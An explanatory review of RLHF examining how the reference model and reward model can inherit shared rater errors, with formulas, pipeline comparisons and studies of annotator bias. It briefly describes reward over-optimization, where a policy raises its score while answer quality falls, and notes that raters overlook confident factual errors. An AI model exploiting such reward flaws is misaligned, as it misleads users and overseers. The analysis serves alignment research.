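# Shared rater pools behind the reference model and the reward model in RLHF

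## What do the reference model and the reward model take from human raters?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers use it when they cannot write a formula for a good answer but can hire people who recognise one. These people, called raters, write example answers, called demonstrations, and compare answers that a model has produced. Developers train a reference model on the demonstrations and a reward model, which scores answers, on the comparisons. They then train the language model to score higher. Because the scores are imperfect, a penalty keeps the language model close to the reference model.

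Both models may learn from the same people, or from different people following the same instructions. A mistake that these raters tend to make can then affect both the reward model's scores and the reference model, which is the safeguard against bad scores. There seems to be no published measurement of how much the two models' errors overlap, so the argument has to rely on related results and inferences from them.

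### Three training steps and one prompt

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the RLHF recipe that later work treats as canonical. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used it to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. RLHF has since become one part of a longer process. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes recent models that go through many rounds of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, some of it on problems with checkable answers. The three original steps are still the place to start, and a single prompt is enough to illustrate them.

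Ouyang and colleagues print a prompt that asks what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed. InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict this accurately, and listed the unpredictable factors before giving the likely outcomes. Ouyang and colleagues class the reply as a simple mistake, since the pumpkin would probably just explode. Below, "it explodes" is the direct answer and "it depends" is the hedged answer.

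In the first step, a rater reads a prompt and writes the answer the model should give. Supervised fine-tuning then raises the probability of that answer, token by token. As Lambert explains, the loss is the same as in pretraining, except that it skips the prompt's tokens, so the model learns to produce answers and not questions. The resulting reference model, written π_ref, therefore learns how often raters give different kinds of answers. If raters hedge in half their demonstrations for a certain type of question, a well-fitted model will hedge about half the time on such questions. The reference model usually stays fixed after this step.

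In the second step a rater sees two or more answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that people often find this much easier than writing an ideal answer from scratch. To turn choices into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ depends only on the gap between their rewards:

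P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Training fits the learned reward r̂ by minimising the average of the loss −log σ(r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l)) over all comparisons, where x is the prompt, y_w is the answer the rater chose and y_l is the one the rater rejected. If raters prefer the hedged pumpkin answer to the direct one 73 per cent of the time, the average loss is lowest when the hedged answer scores about 1 point more, because σ(1) ≈ 0.73.

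Only the gap between the scores of two answers to the same prompt carries information. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, proves that adding the same constant to every score for a prompt leaves the preference probabilities unchanged. The reward model therefore learns which answer raters liked better, but not whether either was good. It learns this preference whatever the cause. Ten times as many comparisons from the same pool would make the estimated gap of 1 more precise, but would not move it toward the value it should have.

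In the third step the developers train a policy π, the language model that users will eventually meet, to maximise

E[r̂(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the expectation runs over answers y that the policy itself produces. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

Suppose a policy gives the hedged answer 90 per cent of the time and the direct answer 10 per cent. If the reference model splits its answers evenly, the policy's KL divergence from it is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The divergence rises to 1.76 nats if the reference model hedges only 10 per cent of the time, and falls to 0.04 if it hedges 80 per cent of the time. The penalty for the same policy therefore varies by a factor of nearly fifty. *ARMOR*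 (2026) describes the same asymmetry: in this direction, KL penalizes the policy for producing answers that are unlikely under the reference model, but not for abandoning good answers that the reference model would have given.

The coefficient β sets the exchange rate between reward and distance. For a fixed prompt the objective has an exact solution, which Zhao derives with a Lagrange multiplier:

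π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r̂(x, y) / β)

If the reference model is equally likely to hedge or not, and the hedged answer's reward is higher by 1, the best policy hedges 73 per cent of the time at β = 1, 88 per cent at β = 0.5 and almost always at β = 0.1. Training only approximates this policy, because nobody can enumerate every possible answer. The formula multiplies two factors, the first set by the raters' demonstrations and the second by their comparisons.

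### Why the penalty is an anchor

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that for any β above zero, the penalty "anchors" the policy to the model it started from. Without a penalty, training can push the policy toward whatever the reward model overrates. This is usually called over-optimization, where the score keeps rising while the real quality of the answers stalls and then falls. The symptoms Lambert lists include repeated text, sudden switches of language, and mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow but badly wrong. He reports that, as of 2026, most RLHF implementations include a KL penalty of this kind.

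*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives two separate reasons to keep the policy close to the reference model. The preference model may be more accurate near the policy that generated its training data, or the developers may already know that the reference policy is safe. Neither reason helps much if all the raters make the same mistake. A reward model with plenty of data near the reference model will estimate the raters' judgement well there, including the mistake. A reference model that learned from the same raters is not known to be safe with respect to that mistake. This point about shared mistakes is an inference from the paper's reasons, not one of its findings.

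Even where the anchor works, it only limits the damage a flawed reward can do. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls KL control a "last-resort hedge" that does not fix the reward itself. It also notes that some large training runs for reasoning models now drop the penalty.

### What the two datasets can share

"The same raters" can mean several things, and they do not all carry the same errors across.

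In the simplest case, the same team of contractors writes the demonstrations and judges the comparisons, as InstructGPT's did. A contractor who finds blunt answers rude will tend to write hedged demonstrations and prefer hedged answers, and one who holds a false belief about pumpkins will probably bring it to both tasks.

The demonstrations and comparisons can share written instructions even when no rater worked on both, so replacing every contractor would not remove an error that comes from the instructions. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that InstructGPT hedges too much partly because they told raters to reward epistemic humility when comparing outputs, and the reward model picked this up. They also wrote the guide that raters followed for demonstrations, so the reference model may have learned the habit too, although that is a guess.

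Shared prompts can cause problems even when no rater has made a mistake. If both datasets draw on the same stock of prompts, they have the same gaps. For example, when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT offered several theories. Ouyang and colleagues attributed this to a shortage of training prompts with false premises. On such questions, the reward model has few examples to learn from, and so does the reference model, which is supposed to keep the policy sensible.

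The comparisons used to train the reward model can also influence the reference model. Ouyang and colleagues chose their final fine-tuned model by its reward model score, so the comparisons affected the reference model before reinforcement learning began. In rejection sampling, a common technique that Lambert describes, the model generates many candidate answers and the developers fine-tune on those the reward model scores highest. If the result becomes the reference model for a later round, the comparisons have shaped it directly, even if the raters who made them never wrote a demonstration.

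The two models may also start from the same weights, which can correlate their errors for reasons that have nothing to do with raters.

### What a rater's error is an error against

Let r* be the true reward, the score an answer deserves by the standard that the training ought to serve, and let π° be an ideal reference model. The reward error is e = r̂ − r*, and the anchor error is a = log π_ref − log π°. Neither error has a value until someone specifies r* and π°.

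One possible standard for rater error is the average judgement of the raters in the pool. By that standard, the 27 per cent who preferred the direct pumpkin answer deviate, and the pool as a whole cannot be wrong by definition. A second is the judgement of a wider population, such as the people who will use the model. If most users would rather hear that the pumpkin explodes, the pool's preference for hedging is a recruitment error. The true reward can differ from both standards, since most users might also prefer the hedged answer even though the pumpkin would in fact explode.

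Theoretical work often assumes that these gaps don't exist. *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* (2025), for example, assumes that there is a ground-truth reward and that each rater's choice follows from it through the Bradley-Terry model. Individual raters may then choose the worse answer, but only at random and not because of a mistake shared across the pool, so enough comparisons recover the true reward.

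People in the wider population also differ in what they prefer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, distinguishes labelling mistakes from real ambiguity, as when one user wants a detailed answer and another finds the same answer too long. Even the pool's average rating is less reliable than it looks, because the same rater can score nearly identical material differently. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined such repeated ratings. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of many chatbots, 136 of 683 such pairs differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One rater gave the same exchange of greetings a 10, a 50 and a 100.

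Random wavering of that sort would average out, but Ghafouri and colleagues found a systematic difference in a second dataset, on harmful prompts. The less consistent raters were also more permissive, by about 13 points, and removing them flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 per cent of prompts. The average judgement of a pool therefore depends on which raters are counted, which makes it an awkward standard for measuring anyone's error.

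### The purpose of annotation decides the standard

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that the choice of standard follows from the raters' role. In his extension model, raters extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide. If the designers disagree with a rater, the rater is wrong. In the evidence model, raters supply independent evidence, either about a fact or about what some community believes, which gives the designers reason to listen even when they disagree. In the authority model, raters settle the matter because of who they are. They act as a small legislature, and their claim to authority is plausible only if they are a representative sample of the public.

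How to judge a shared pool depends on which of these purposes it serves. Coyne classes InstructGPT under extension because its developers said they were aligning the model to "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". If that is the aim, shared instructions are partly the target rather than a flaw. Designers who want humble answers will want raters to write humble demonstrations and favor humility in comparisons, so when the reference model and the reward model agree on this, the instructions have worked as intended.

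Still, written instructions are an imperfect record of what designers want. The researchers asked for epistemic humility, but they also called the pumpkin answer a mistake. They told raters to prioritize helpfulness during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation, saying that these were what they really cared about. Where the instructions differ from what the designers want, they are wrong even by the designers' own standard, and both datasets can inherit the error.

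Shared instructions look much worse on the evidence model. Coyne places Anthropic's 2022 work on a helpful and harmless assistant under this model because its developers mostly let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. He adds that the developers diluted the workers' judgement with their own by discussing hard cases with them in a chat channel. By the same reasoning, an instruction that tilts every rater one way makes their judgements less independent, so their agreement is less informative. On the authority model, it is fine in itself for the same people to write and compare responses, provided they are representative, but instructions that steer them toward the designers' view undercut the reason for asking them.

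A single comparison can fall under more than one of these models. Whether the pumpkin explodes is a question of fact, which Coyne would assign to the evidence model, but he would mostly leave the designers to decide how cautious the answer should sound, since that is a matter of style. He recommends that developers collect such judgements separately. Most comparison data holds one overall verdict per pair, so one cannot tell from a reward gap of 1 in favour of the hedged answer how much is due to a style the designers wanted and how much to a mistake about pumpkins.

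## How common is it for the same raters or instructions to supply both?

There seems to be no survey of how many developers use the same raters for both demonstrations and comparisons, and only a handful of papers describe their data collection closely enough to check. InstructGPT is the only clear case of a single team supplying both. In two other pipelines, the people who judged answers did not contribute to the reference model. In several pipelines, the comparisons also influence the reference model, and this link has probably mattered more as models have taken over writing demonstrations.

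### One team for writing, judging and testing

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the labelling company Scale AI to write InstructGPT's demonstrations, rank model outputs and carry out the main evaluations. Because the contractors graded a model trained on their own work, they could have rated a mistake they shared as good output. The researchers hired a separate group for a smaller check.

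Ouyang and colleagues used one screening process for both tasks. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked model outputs, and the researchers measured how often the candidates agreed with them. Candidates also wrote demonstrations for a few sensitive prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7, and said which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. The researchers made the final choice subjectively, with soft cutoffs of 75 per cent agreement on flagging and ranking, and 6 out of 7 for demonstrations. This favoured people who shared the researchers' judgement in both tasks, so candidates who would have resisted the researchers' mistakes were presumably less likely to be hired.

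The researchers also wrote the guidance for both tasks, revised it during the project and answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room, so one answer could affect both datasets. They kept the team small because it is easier to stay in close contact with a few full-time workers.

This close supervision began because contractors in an earlier OpenAI project had often given high ratings to summaries that the researchers thought were average. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) gave contractors paid training, feedback, office hours and occasional video calls, and dismissed the weakest performers. On one set of comparisons, these contractors agreed with the researchers 77 per cent of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73 per cent of the time. Such training makes individual raters more consistent, but it also teaches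 them all the same standard, so they share any mistake in it.

WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that answers questions by searching the web, probably drew its demonstrations and comparisons from a shared pool of raters, as InstructGPT did. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) reports about 6,200 demonstrations and 21,500 comparisons from 56 contractors, five of whom provided about half the data. It describes one recruitment process for both tasks but does not report how many contractors did both.

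The two tasks had separate instruction documents, but Nakano and colleagues say that both emphasized very similar criteria. Answers had to be relevant, coherent and supported by trustworthy references. Contractors comparing answers did not have to research whether a claim was true, only whether a reliable reference or common knowledge supported it. If demonstrators followed the same rule, a false claim cited to a reputable source could have entered the demonstrations and also helped answers win comparisons.

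Some evidence also suggests that the choice of pool matters. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's account of its chat models, reports that annotations from different vendors could produce markedly different model performance. Some of that difference may come from carelessness at the worse vendors, so it doesn't establish that a vendor's raters make the same errors. But it suggests that they have enough in common to affect the model.

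### How far the prompts overlap

InstructGPT's two datasets had the same raters but drew on different mixtures of prompts. Ouyang and colleagues list the training prompts by source:

| Training stage | Written by contractors | Submitted by customers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Demonstrations | 11,295 | 1,430 |
| Comparisons | 6,623 | 26,584 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 |

Contractors wrote 89 per cent of the prompts for demonstrations but only 20 per cent of those for comparisons. The count of 11,295 contractor-written demonstration prompts overstates their variety, because the researchers built several training examples from a single instruction by attaching different sets of worked examples.

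The reinforcement learning stage used only customers' prompts. The reward model had far more human judgement to learn from on these prompts than the reference model, since contractors ranked four to nine outputs per prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons. The reference model had to generalise mostly from tasks that contractors had made up. The comparisons therefore covered some cases that the demonstrations missed.

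The demonstrations could still limit what the reward model learned from the comparisons. Most outputs the contractors ranked came from models already fine-tuned on demonstrations. If the team had nearly always hedged in its answers about pumpkins, those models would seldom have given the direct answer, and contractors would have had few chances to prefer it. This is an inference from the procedure, and nobody seems to have measured how often it happens.

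WebGPT used completely separate questions for demonstrations, comparisons and reinforcement learning. But 92 per cent of the demonstration questions and 98 per cent of the comparison questions came from one Reddit forum, "Explain Like I'm Five". Separating the questions prevents a model from memorising an answer in one stage and being given the same question in the next, but it does not help with subjects that the forum's users rarely ask about.

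### Pipelines with different writers and judges

OpenAI's 2020 summarisation project took the data for its reference model and its reward model from almost completely separate groups. Stiennon and colleagues fine-tuned the reference model on summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. By OpenAI's account, about 80 contractors then made the comparisons for the reward model. The Reddit users had never seen the contractors' instructions and were writing for other readers of the site.

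The researchers still influenced both datasets. They wrote the instructions for the comparisons and filtered the demonstrations by forum, topic, profanity and length, which left 123,169 posts. The comparisons drew on the same Reddit collection, about two thirds of which concerned relationships.

The separation let contractors check the Reddit users' work. Contractors compared model summaries with the Reddit users' originals as well as with other model summaries. An original appears in about 28,000 of the roughly 65,000 comparisons used to train the final reward models, by a count of the published training data. If Reddit users tended to leave out something important, contractors could rate their summaries lower for it.

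The two groups did have different tastes. In the final tests, contractors preferred the larger trained model's summaries to the originals about 70 per cent of the time. That fell to 65 per cent after the researchers controlled for length, because contractors liked longer summaries and the model had learned to write up to the limit. The reference model had learned from people who wrote shorter ones, so the KL penalty presumably pulled against the change, though not hard enough to stop it. An anchor from a different group can resist a reward error, but it needs enough weight to do so. (Longer summaries may not have been an error here, since they also covered more of the post.)

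This separation seems to have come from convenience. Reddit already had millions of summaries, and Stiennon and colleagues thought collecting a comparable set of high-quality demonstrations would be too expensive. InstructGPT's developers had no such archive. Customers rarely sent GPT-3 the kind of instruction the developers needed, so contractors had to write the first prompts as well as the answers.

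Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, separated the reference model from the raters in another way, by leaving out the demonstration stage. They used context distillation to train the reference model to behave as if it had been prompted with examples of helpful, honest and harmless dialogue. Crowdworkers chatted with models and picked one of two replies at each turn, but they wrote no answers for the reference model to imitate.

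The crowdworkers were also less closely tied to the researchers' views than OpenAI's contractors were, and agreed with the researchers only about 63 per cent of the time. They were still a narrow group, and at one stage about 20 of them had produced around 80 per cent of the data. The researchers chose whom to keep mainly by the quality of their writing, guessing that good writers would also be good judges.

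The anchor in this pipeline was fairly independent but had little influence. Bai and colleagues set the KL coefficient at 0.001 and remark that the penalty "might actually be wholly unnecessary". The divergence typically stayed below 100 nats, so the penalty took less than 0.1 points off the reward. On their scale, a gap of 0.1 means that raters would prefer the higher-scoring answer about 52.5 per cent of the time.

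### When the comparisons shape the anchor

Comparisons have the mildest effect on the reference model when developers use the reward model only to decide when fine-tuning should stop.

InstructGPT's anchor and reward model shared raters, but the developers did not use the raters' comparisons to choose the anchor. The main text of Ouyang and colleagues suggests that they did, as reported above, but the appendix makes clear that there were two fine-tuned models. The one chosen by reward score, after 16 passes through the demonstrations, was a baseline for the evaluations. Ouyang and colleagues measured the penalty from the other, which was trained for only 2 passes, with 10 per cent pretraining text mixed in. They chose its learning rate by how well the model predicted held-out demonstrations and pretraining text.

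In WebGPT, the comparisons used to train the reward model also influenced the reference model. Nakano and colleagues used the reward model's score to decide when to stop fine-tuning, and that score usually kept rising after the model had begun to get worse at predicting held-out demonstrations. The resulting model then served as the reference for the KL penalty. The stopping rule probably passed on only a little of the information in the comparisons, because a choice among at most 12 stopping points carries less than 4 bits. The researchers also tuned other settings by similar criteria, which would add somewhat more.

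Rejection sampling gives the reward model much more influence over the reference model. *Llama 2* reports that Meta stopped collecting demonstrations at 27,540, after its researchers checked 180 examples by hand and found that the fine-tuned model's answers were often as good as the human ones. They then focused on comparisons and collected about 1.4 million, or roughly 51 for every demonstration. In later rounds, Meta fine-tuned on the answers that the reward model scored highest, treating each one as the "new gold standard", so the reward model was in effect selecting the demonstrations.

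Up to the fourth version, Meta used only this method. After that it ran reinforcement learning from the model that rejection sampling had produced. If the KL penalty is measured from that starting point, as is usual, the anchor has already moved toward whatever the reward model overrates. Stiennon and colleagues give a formula for how far choosing the best of N answers moves a distribution:

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

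For N = 64 this comes to about 3.2 nats. A model that learned to reproduce those choices exactly would start reinforcement learning 3.2 nats away from its predecessor, and the new penalty would not include that distance. Meta also generated these answers only with its largest, 70-billion-parameter model and fine-tuned the smaller ones on them, so an error in the reward model could affect every model in the family.

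Meta combined writing and judging more closely in its next generation of models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes annotators who compared answers from two different models and then edited the one they preferred. Some of the resulting comparisons rank three answers, with the edited version first, the chosen one second and the rejected one last. The same person therefore produces the top answer and ranks it first. An annotator who thinks every answer needs another caveat will add one and rank the result above the original. Meta also gathered new fine-tuning data in each of six rounds, some of it generated by the latest models, which earlier comparisons had already shaped.

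### A reference model made from the preferred answers

The overlap is strongest when one set of comparisons supplies everything, which can happen with direct preference optimization (DPO). As Coyne notes, DPO leaves out the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning stage. The developers train the policy on the comparisons directly. To do so they rearrange the formula for the best policy, π ∝ π_ref · exp(r̂/β), so that it gives the reward:

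r̂(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + c(x)

The term c(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the reward of one answer from that of another. Putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry model gives the loss for each comparison:

−log σ(β log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)))

where y_w is again the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one. The reward model has disappeared from this expression, but the reference model is still there and has to come from somewhere. A developer who has comparisons but no demonstrations can make one by fine-tuning on the preferred answer from each pair. The same choices by the same people then determine both the anchor and the reward that the policy implies.

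In the pumpkin example, where raters prefer the hedged answer 73 per cent of the time and the reward gap is 1, a reference model that fits the preferred answers perfectly will itself hedge 73 per cent of the time before any preference training. The best policy then hedges more often than it would with an anchor that splits its answers evenly:

| KL coefficient | Even anchor | Anchor made from the preferred answers |
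|---|---:|---:|
| β = 1 | 73% | 88% |
| β = 0.5 | 88% | 95% |

If the comparisons imply a reward gap of d between hedging and not hedging, the reward contributes d/β to the log-odds of hedging. A reference model trained on the same comparisons contributes a further d, so the preference is counted twice. This does no harm if the raters are right, but if they are wrong, the reference model adds to the error it is meant to limit.

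Llama 3 was a less extreme case. Meta used DPO but also gathered fine-tuning data separately from the comparisons. It trained the reward model on all the comparisons available in each round and used only the latest batches for DPO.

### Shared weights

Most of these pipelines also start the two models from related weights. Stiennon et al. and Nakano et al. both built their reward models from models already fine-tuned on demonstrations. The demonstrations can therefore influence the reward, whereas with rejection sampling the reward influences the reference model.

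*Llama 2* describes starting the reward models from chat model checkpoints, because a reward model that lacks the chat model's knowledge may favour made-up answers. Separating the two completely could therefore introduce errors. InstructGPT's final reward model started from a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on public language datasets, although Ouyang and colleagues found similar results when they started from the demonstration model. They were comparing how well the reward models worked, however, and two equally good reward models can make different mistakes.

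### AI raters and a shared guideline

AI models that replace human raters may still follow the same instructions. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a reward model project in which AI judges labelled comparisons using the same guideline as the human annotators. The developers removed only the passages about using language models and, for judges that could not browse, those about searching the web. They added up to eight labelled examples and the pair to be judged.

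The judges included models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba's Qwen family. Mixing them should dilute mistakes peculiar to one model. It would do less to correct for a mistake in the guideline, which every judge reads, or a habit all the models picked up from similar training data.

The project produced a reward model but no reference model, so whether the errors overlap depends on which reference model its users pair with it. A developer might fine-tune a reference model on answers written by one of the models that served as a judge. That AI rater would then have contributed to both datasets, even if no person had. If a single model wrote all the demonstrations and judged all the comparisons, the pool would be narrower than any team of contractors. InstructGPT's contractors disagreed with each other on about 27 per cent of comparisons. Repeated calls to one model also vary,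 but they all come from the same weights, so running the model more often would not average out its biases.

A single reward model project cannot show how common these practices are among the leading developers in 2026. Technical reports often omit reasoning that would help. Coyne finds that pipelines differ strikingly in how they select, instruct and check raters, and that the justifications are "often partial, implicit, or left entirely unstated".

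### The documented pipelines side by side

The six pipelines below cannot be used to estimate a percentage either. Three come from OpenAI teams that shared several members, and all six date from 2024 or earlier. "Not disclosed" means the developers describe the raters but not how many did both tasks. "Unclear" means the published descriptions discussed above do not show whether the same raters or instructions supplied both.

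| Pipeline | Same people? | Same instructions? | Same prompts? | Do comparisons shape the anchor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summaries (2020) | No | No | Same Reddit collection | No sign of it |
| WebGPT (2021) | One pool, overlap not disclosed | Separate documents, very similar criteria | Same main source, different questions | Yes, through the stopping point |
| InstructGPT (2022) | Yes | Same authors for both tasks | Partly, in very different proportions | No, only the baseline |
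| Anthropic's assistant (2022) | No, raters wrote no demonstrations | No | No demonstration prompts | No |
| Llama 2 (2023) | Unclear | Unclear | Annotators wrote prompts for both | Yes, through rejection sampling, if the penalty starts there |
| Llama 3 (2024) | Yes for edited answers, otherwise unclear | Unclear | Yes for edited answers, otherwise unclear | Yes, through repeated rounds |

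## Which rater errors reach both datasets?

When the same people write demonstrations and judge comparisons, their mistakes in one dataset may not appear in the other. Writing an answer and judging one are different activities, so a habit that affects one may have no effect on the other, or even the opposite effect. Researchers have mostly studied the two separately and with different people, so they know far more about the errors in each than about how those errors are related.

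The source of an error also matters. One rater may have a habit that the others lack, most people who do this work may share a weakness, or the researchers' instructions may contain a mistake. A large team dilutes one person's habits, but not a shared weakness or a bad instruction.

### Individual habits

People leave recognisable traces in the examples they write. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) looked for these traces in three datasets that crowdworkers wrote to train and test language models. OpenBookQA contains science questions, and CommonsenseQA contains questions about everyday knowledge. For MNLI, workers wrote sentences that a given sentence implied, contradicted or left open. Geva and colleagues trained BERT, then a widely used language model, on each dataset with and without a tag identifying the writer.

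| Dataset | Examples | Writers | Accuracy without tag | Accuracy with tag |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenBookQA | 5,457 | 84 | 52.2% | 56.4% |
| CommonsenseQA | 11,096 | 132 | 53.6% | 55.3% |
| MNLI | 402,517 | 380 | 82.9% | 84.5% |

Knowing the writer improved accuracy on all three datasets, although the small gain on CommonsenseQA could be due to chance (p = 0.12). BERT could also often identify an example's writer from the text alone. Its F1 scores were 0.76 to 0.91 (1 is perfect) for the five most prolific CommonsenseQA writers, but below 0.5 for the five most prolific MNLI writers.

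Geva and colleagues then tested BERT on examples by writers whose work was not in its training data. On OpenBookQA, its accuracy on small groups of these writers was 12 to 23 points lower than on random samples of the same size. On the other two datasets, accuracy fell for only about half the groups.

The researchers tested whether unfamiliar writers had simply written harder questions. For each of the most prolific writers in turn, they moved 10 to 30 per cent of the writer's examples into the training data and removed other examples to keep its size constant. On the two smaller datasets, accuracy on the writer's remaining examples rose by 10 to 20 points. Accuracy would not have risen this way if the questions were simply harder, so BERT had evidently lacked training on the writer's habits. Accuracy on MNLI barely changed, perhaps because that dataset is much larger and depends less on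 a few people.

RLHF datasets can also depend on a few people. In WebGPT, five of the 56 contractors supplied about half the data. By one estimate, individual habits would therefore average out no better than in a team of 18 equally productive people. The estimate is 1 divided by the sum of the contractors' squared shares of the work. It assumes that the five busiest contractors contributed equally and so did the other 51, and it would be lower if they didn't.

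These experiments concern writing only. A personal habit can reach both datasets only if the person carries it from one task to another, and some evidence suggests that people can do this. In *Cascading Biases*, Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022) asked 73 crowdworkers to write 1,225 multiple-choice questions about Wikipedia passages. They tracked signs of mental shortcuts, such as rushing, copying from the passage, listing the correct answer first, or taking it from the passage's first or last sentence. Forty-nine of the workers also took tests of cognitive reflection, which are puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. Shortcuts in writing correlated moderately with results on the puzzles, so the tendency to take shortcuts seems to depend partly on the person.

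The shortcuts also affected models trained on the questions. A model trained on questions from the third of workers who scored highest on a combined measure of shortcut use answered 83.4 per cent of the remaining questions correctly, compared with 86.9 per cent for a model trained on questions from randomly chosen workers. Accuracy dropped for six of the seven measures, though some of the drops could be due to chance.

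A rater who skims a passage before writing about it might also skim the answers in a comparison. Malaviya and colleagues cite an earlier finding that crowdworkers are prone to cognitive biases when judging relevance, but their own study did not include a judging task. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioural measures did little or nothing to predict which raters would judge similar prompts inconsistently, which counts against a general trait of carelessness. The two studies used different measures of personality and behaviour, so they do not contradict each other, but together they give no strong reason to expect that a careless writer will also be an inconsistent judge.

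*Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) comes closer to following one person across both tasks, because it describes how individual annotators label examples and how they explain their labels in writing. One profile describes an annotator who labels cautiously, avoids strong statements, and writes concise explanations that may lack explicit evidence. Unlike someone writing a demonstration, an annotator writing an explanation is justifying a label they have already chosen, so the two would tend to match anyway. The similarity is therefore weaker evidence of a single temperament than it looks.

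### What instructions do to writing

Instructions can give a whole team the same habit. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, examined 14 benchmarks whose creators had shown crowdworkers example questions before asking them to write their own. For each benchmark they identified the most common word pattern in the examples, such as questions beginning "What is the name". On average, 72.7 per cent of the examples and 60.5 per cent of the workers' questions followed this pattern. Workers sometimes exaggerated the pattern. In Quoref, a reading comprehension benchmark, it appeared in about 36 per cent of the examples and 59 per cent of the workers' questions.

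Some of these patterns may just be the natural way to ask, since it is hard to write many questions about the duration of events without "how long". Parmar and colleagues therefore ran a small experiment in which ten graduate students in language processing wrote questions for two of the benchmarks, from instructions with or without examples.

| Pattern | With examples | Without examples |
|---|---:|---:|
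| "How long" (duration of events) | 68% | 38% |
| "What is the name" (Quoref) | 32% | 8% |

The examples nearly doubled the use of one pattern and quadrupled the use of the other. Ten students are too few for precise estimates, but the difference supports the idea that writers copy what they see in the instructions. Even without examples, 38 per cent of the questions about duration used "how long", so the raw overlap in the 14 benchmarks probably overstates the effect.

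Models trained on such data generalized poorly beyond its dominant patterns. On DROP, a benchmark that requires arithmetic about a text, Parmar and colleagues trained a model only on questions with the dominant pattern, "How many" followed by a unit such as yards or field goals. It scored 75.7 on new questions of that kind and 31.8 on other questions. Larger models usually generalized better, so the effect may be weaker in today's systems, which are far larger than any that Parmar and colleagues tested.

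Raters could also copy phrasing from a handful of sample answers in a demonstration guide, and a reference model trained on their demonstrations would learn that phrasing. The same raters might not prefer it when comparing answers, though. People often copy an example because it saves effort, and that reason doesn't apply to comparisons.

### What instructions do to judging

Instructions affect ratings by telling raters what to look for. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) divided crowdworkers into two groups. One group checked model outputs for errors such as false claims, repetition and irrelevance, and then rated their overall quality. The other group rated the quality of the same outputs by whatever criteria they thought important. Quality ratings followed the errors more closely in the group that had checked for them, which Hosking and colleagues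 attribute to priming. Some of the difference could also have arisen because raters in that group tried to keep their quality ratings consistent with the errors they had marked.

The two datasets seem most likely to share an error when the instructions for both tasks contain the same mistake, but this is an inference from separate experiments on writing and judging. Nobody appears to have changed one instruction and measured its effect on both.

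Vague words may also have consistent effects. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Having the same rater repeat a comparison would not expose the difference, because each rater's interpretation is stable. Raters would presumably apply the same interpretation in their own writing. If an instruction leads all raters to the same meaning, and it is not the one the developers need, both datasets would be skewed in the same direction.

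### What judges overlook

Most raters share some errors of judgment, although pools can differ in how strongly they show them. Hosking and colleagues found that a confident tone hides factual mistakes from raters. They had models answer prompts in several styles, including a "cautious, defensive and uncertain" style and an authoritative, persuasive one. Crowdworkers marked factual errors in 1,500 outputs, and the researchers checked about 300 of these themselves. The results exclude refusals.

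| Style of answer | Crowdworkers marked a factual error | Researchers marked a factual error |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No special style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found errors in assertive answers about twice as often as in cautious ones. The crowdworkers noticed errors in assertive answers less than a third as often as in cautious ones, even though their instructions told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers' percentages are rough, because the 300 outputs were spread over five styles, about 60 for each, and the researchers knew what they were testing. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.

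Even errors that crowdworkers noticed had a limited effect on ratings. In a related experiment on 900 outputs, refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating most, and factual errors lowered it much less. A reward model trained on such ratings would tend to penalize false claims only lightly, especially confident ones.

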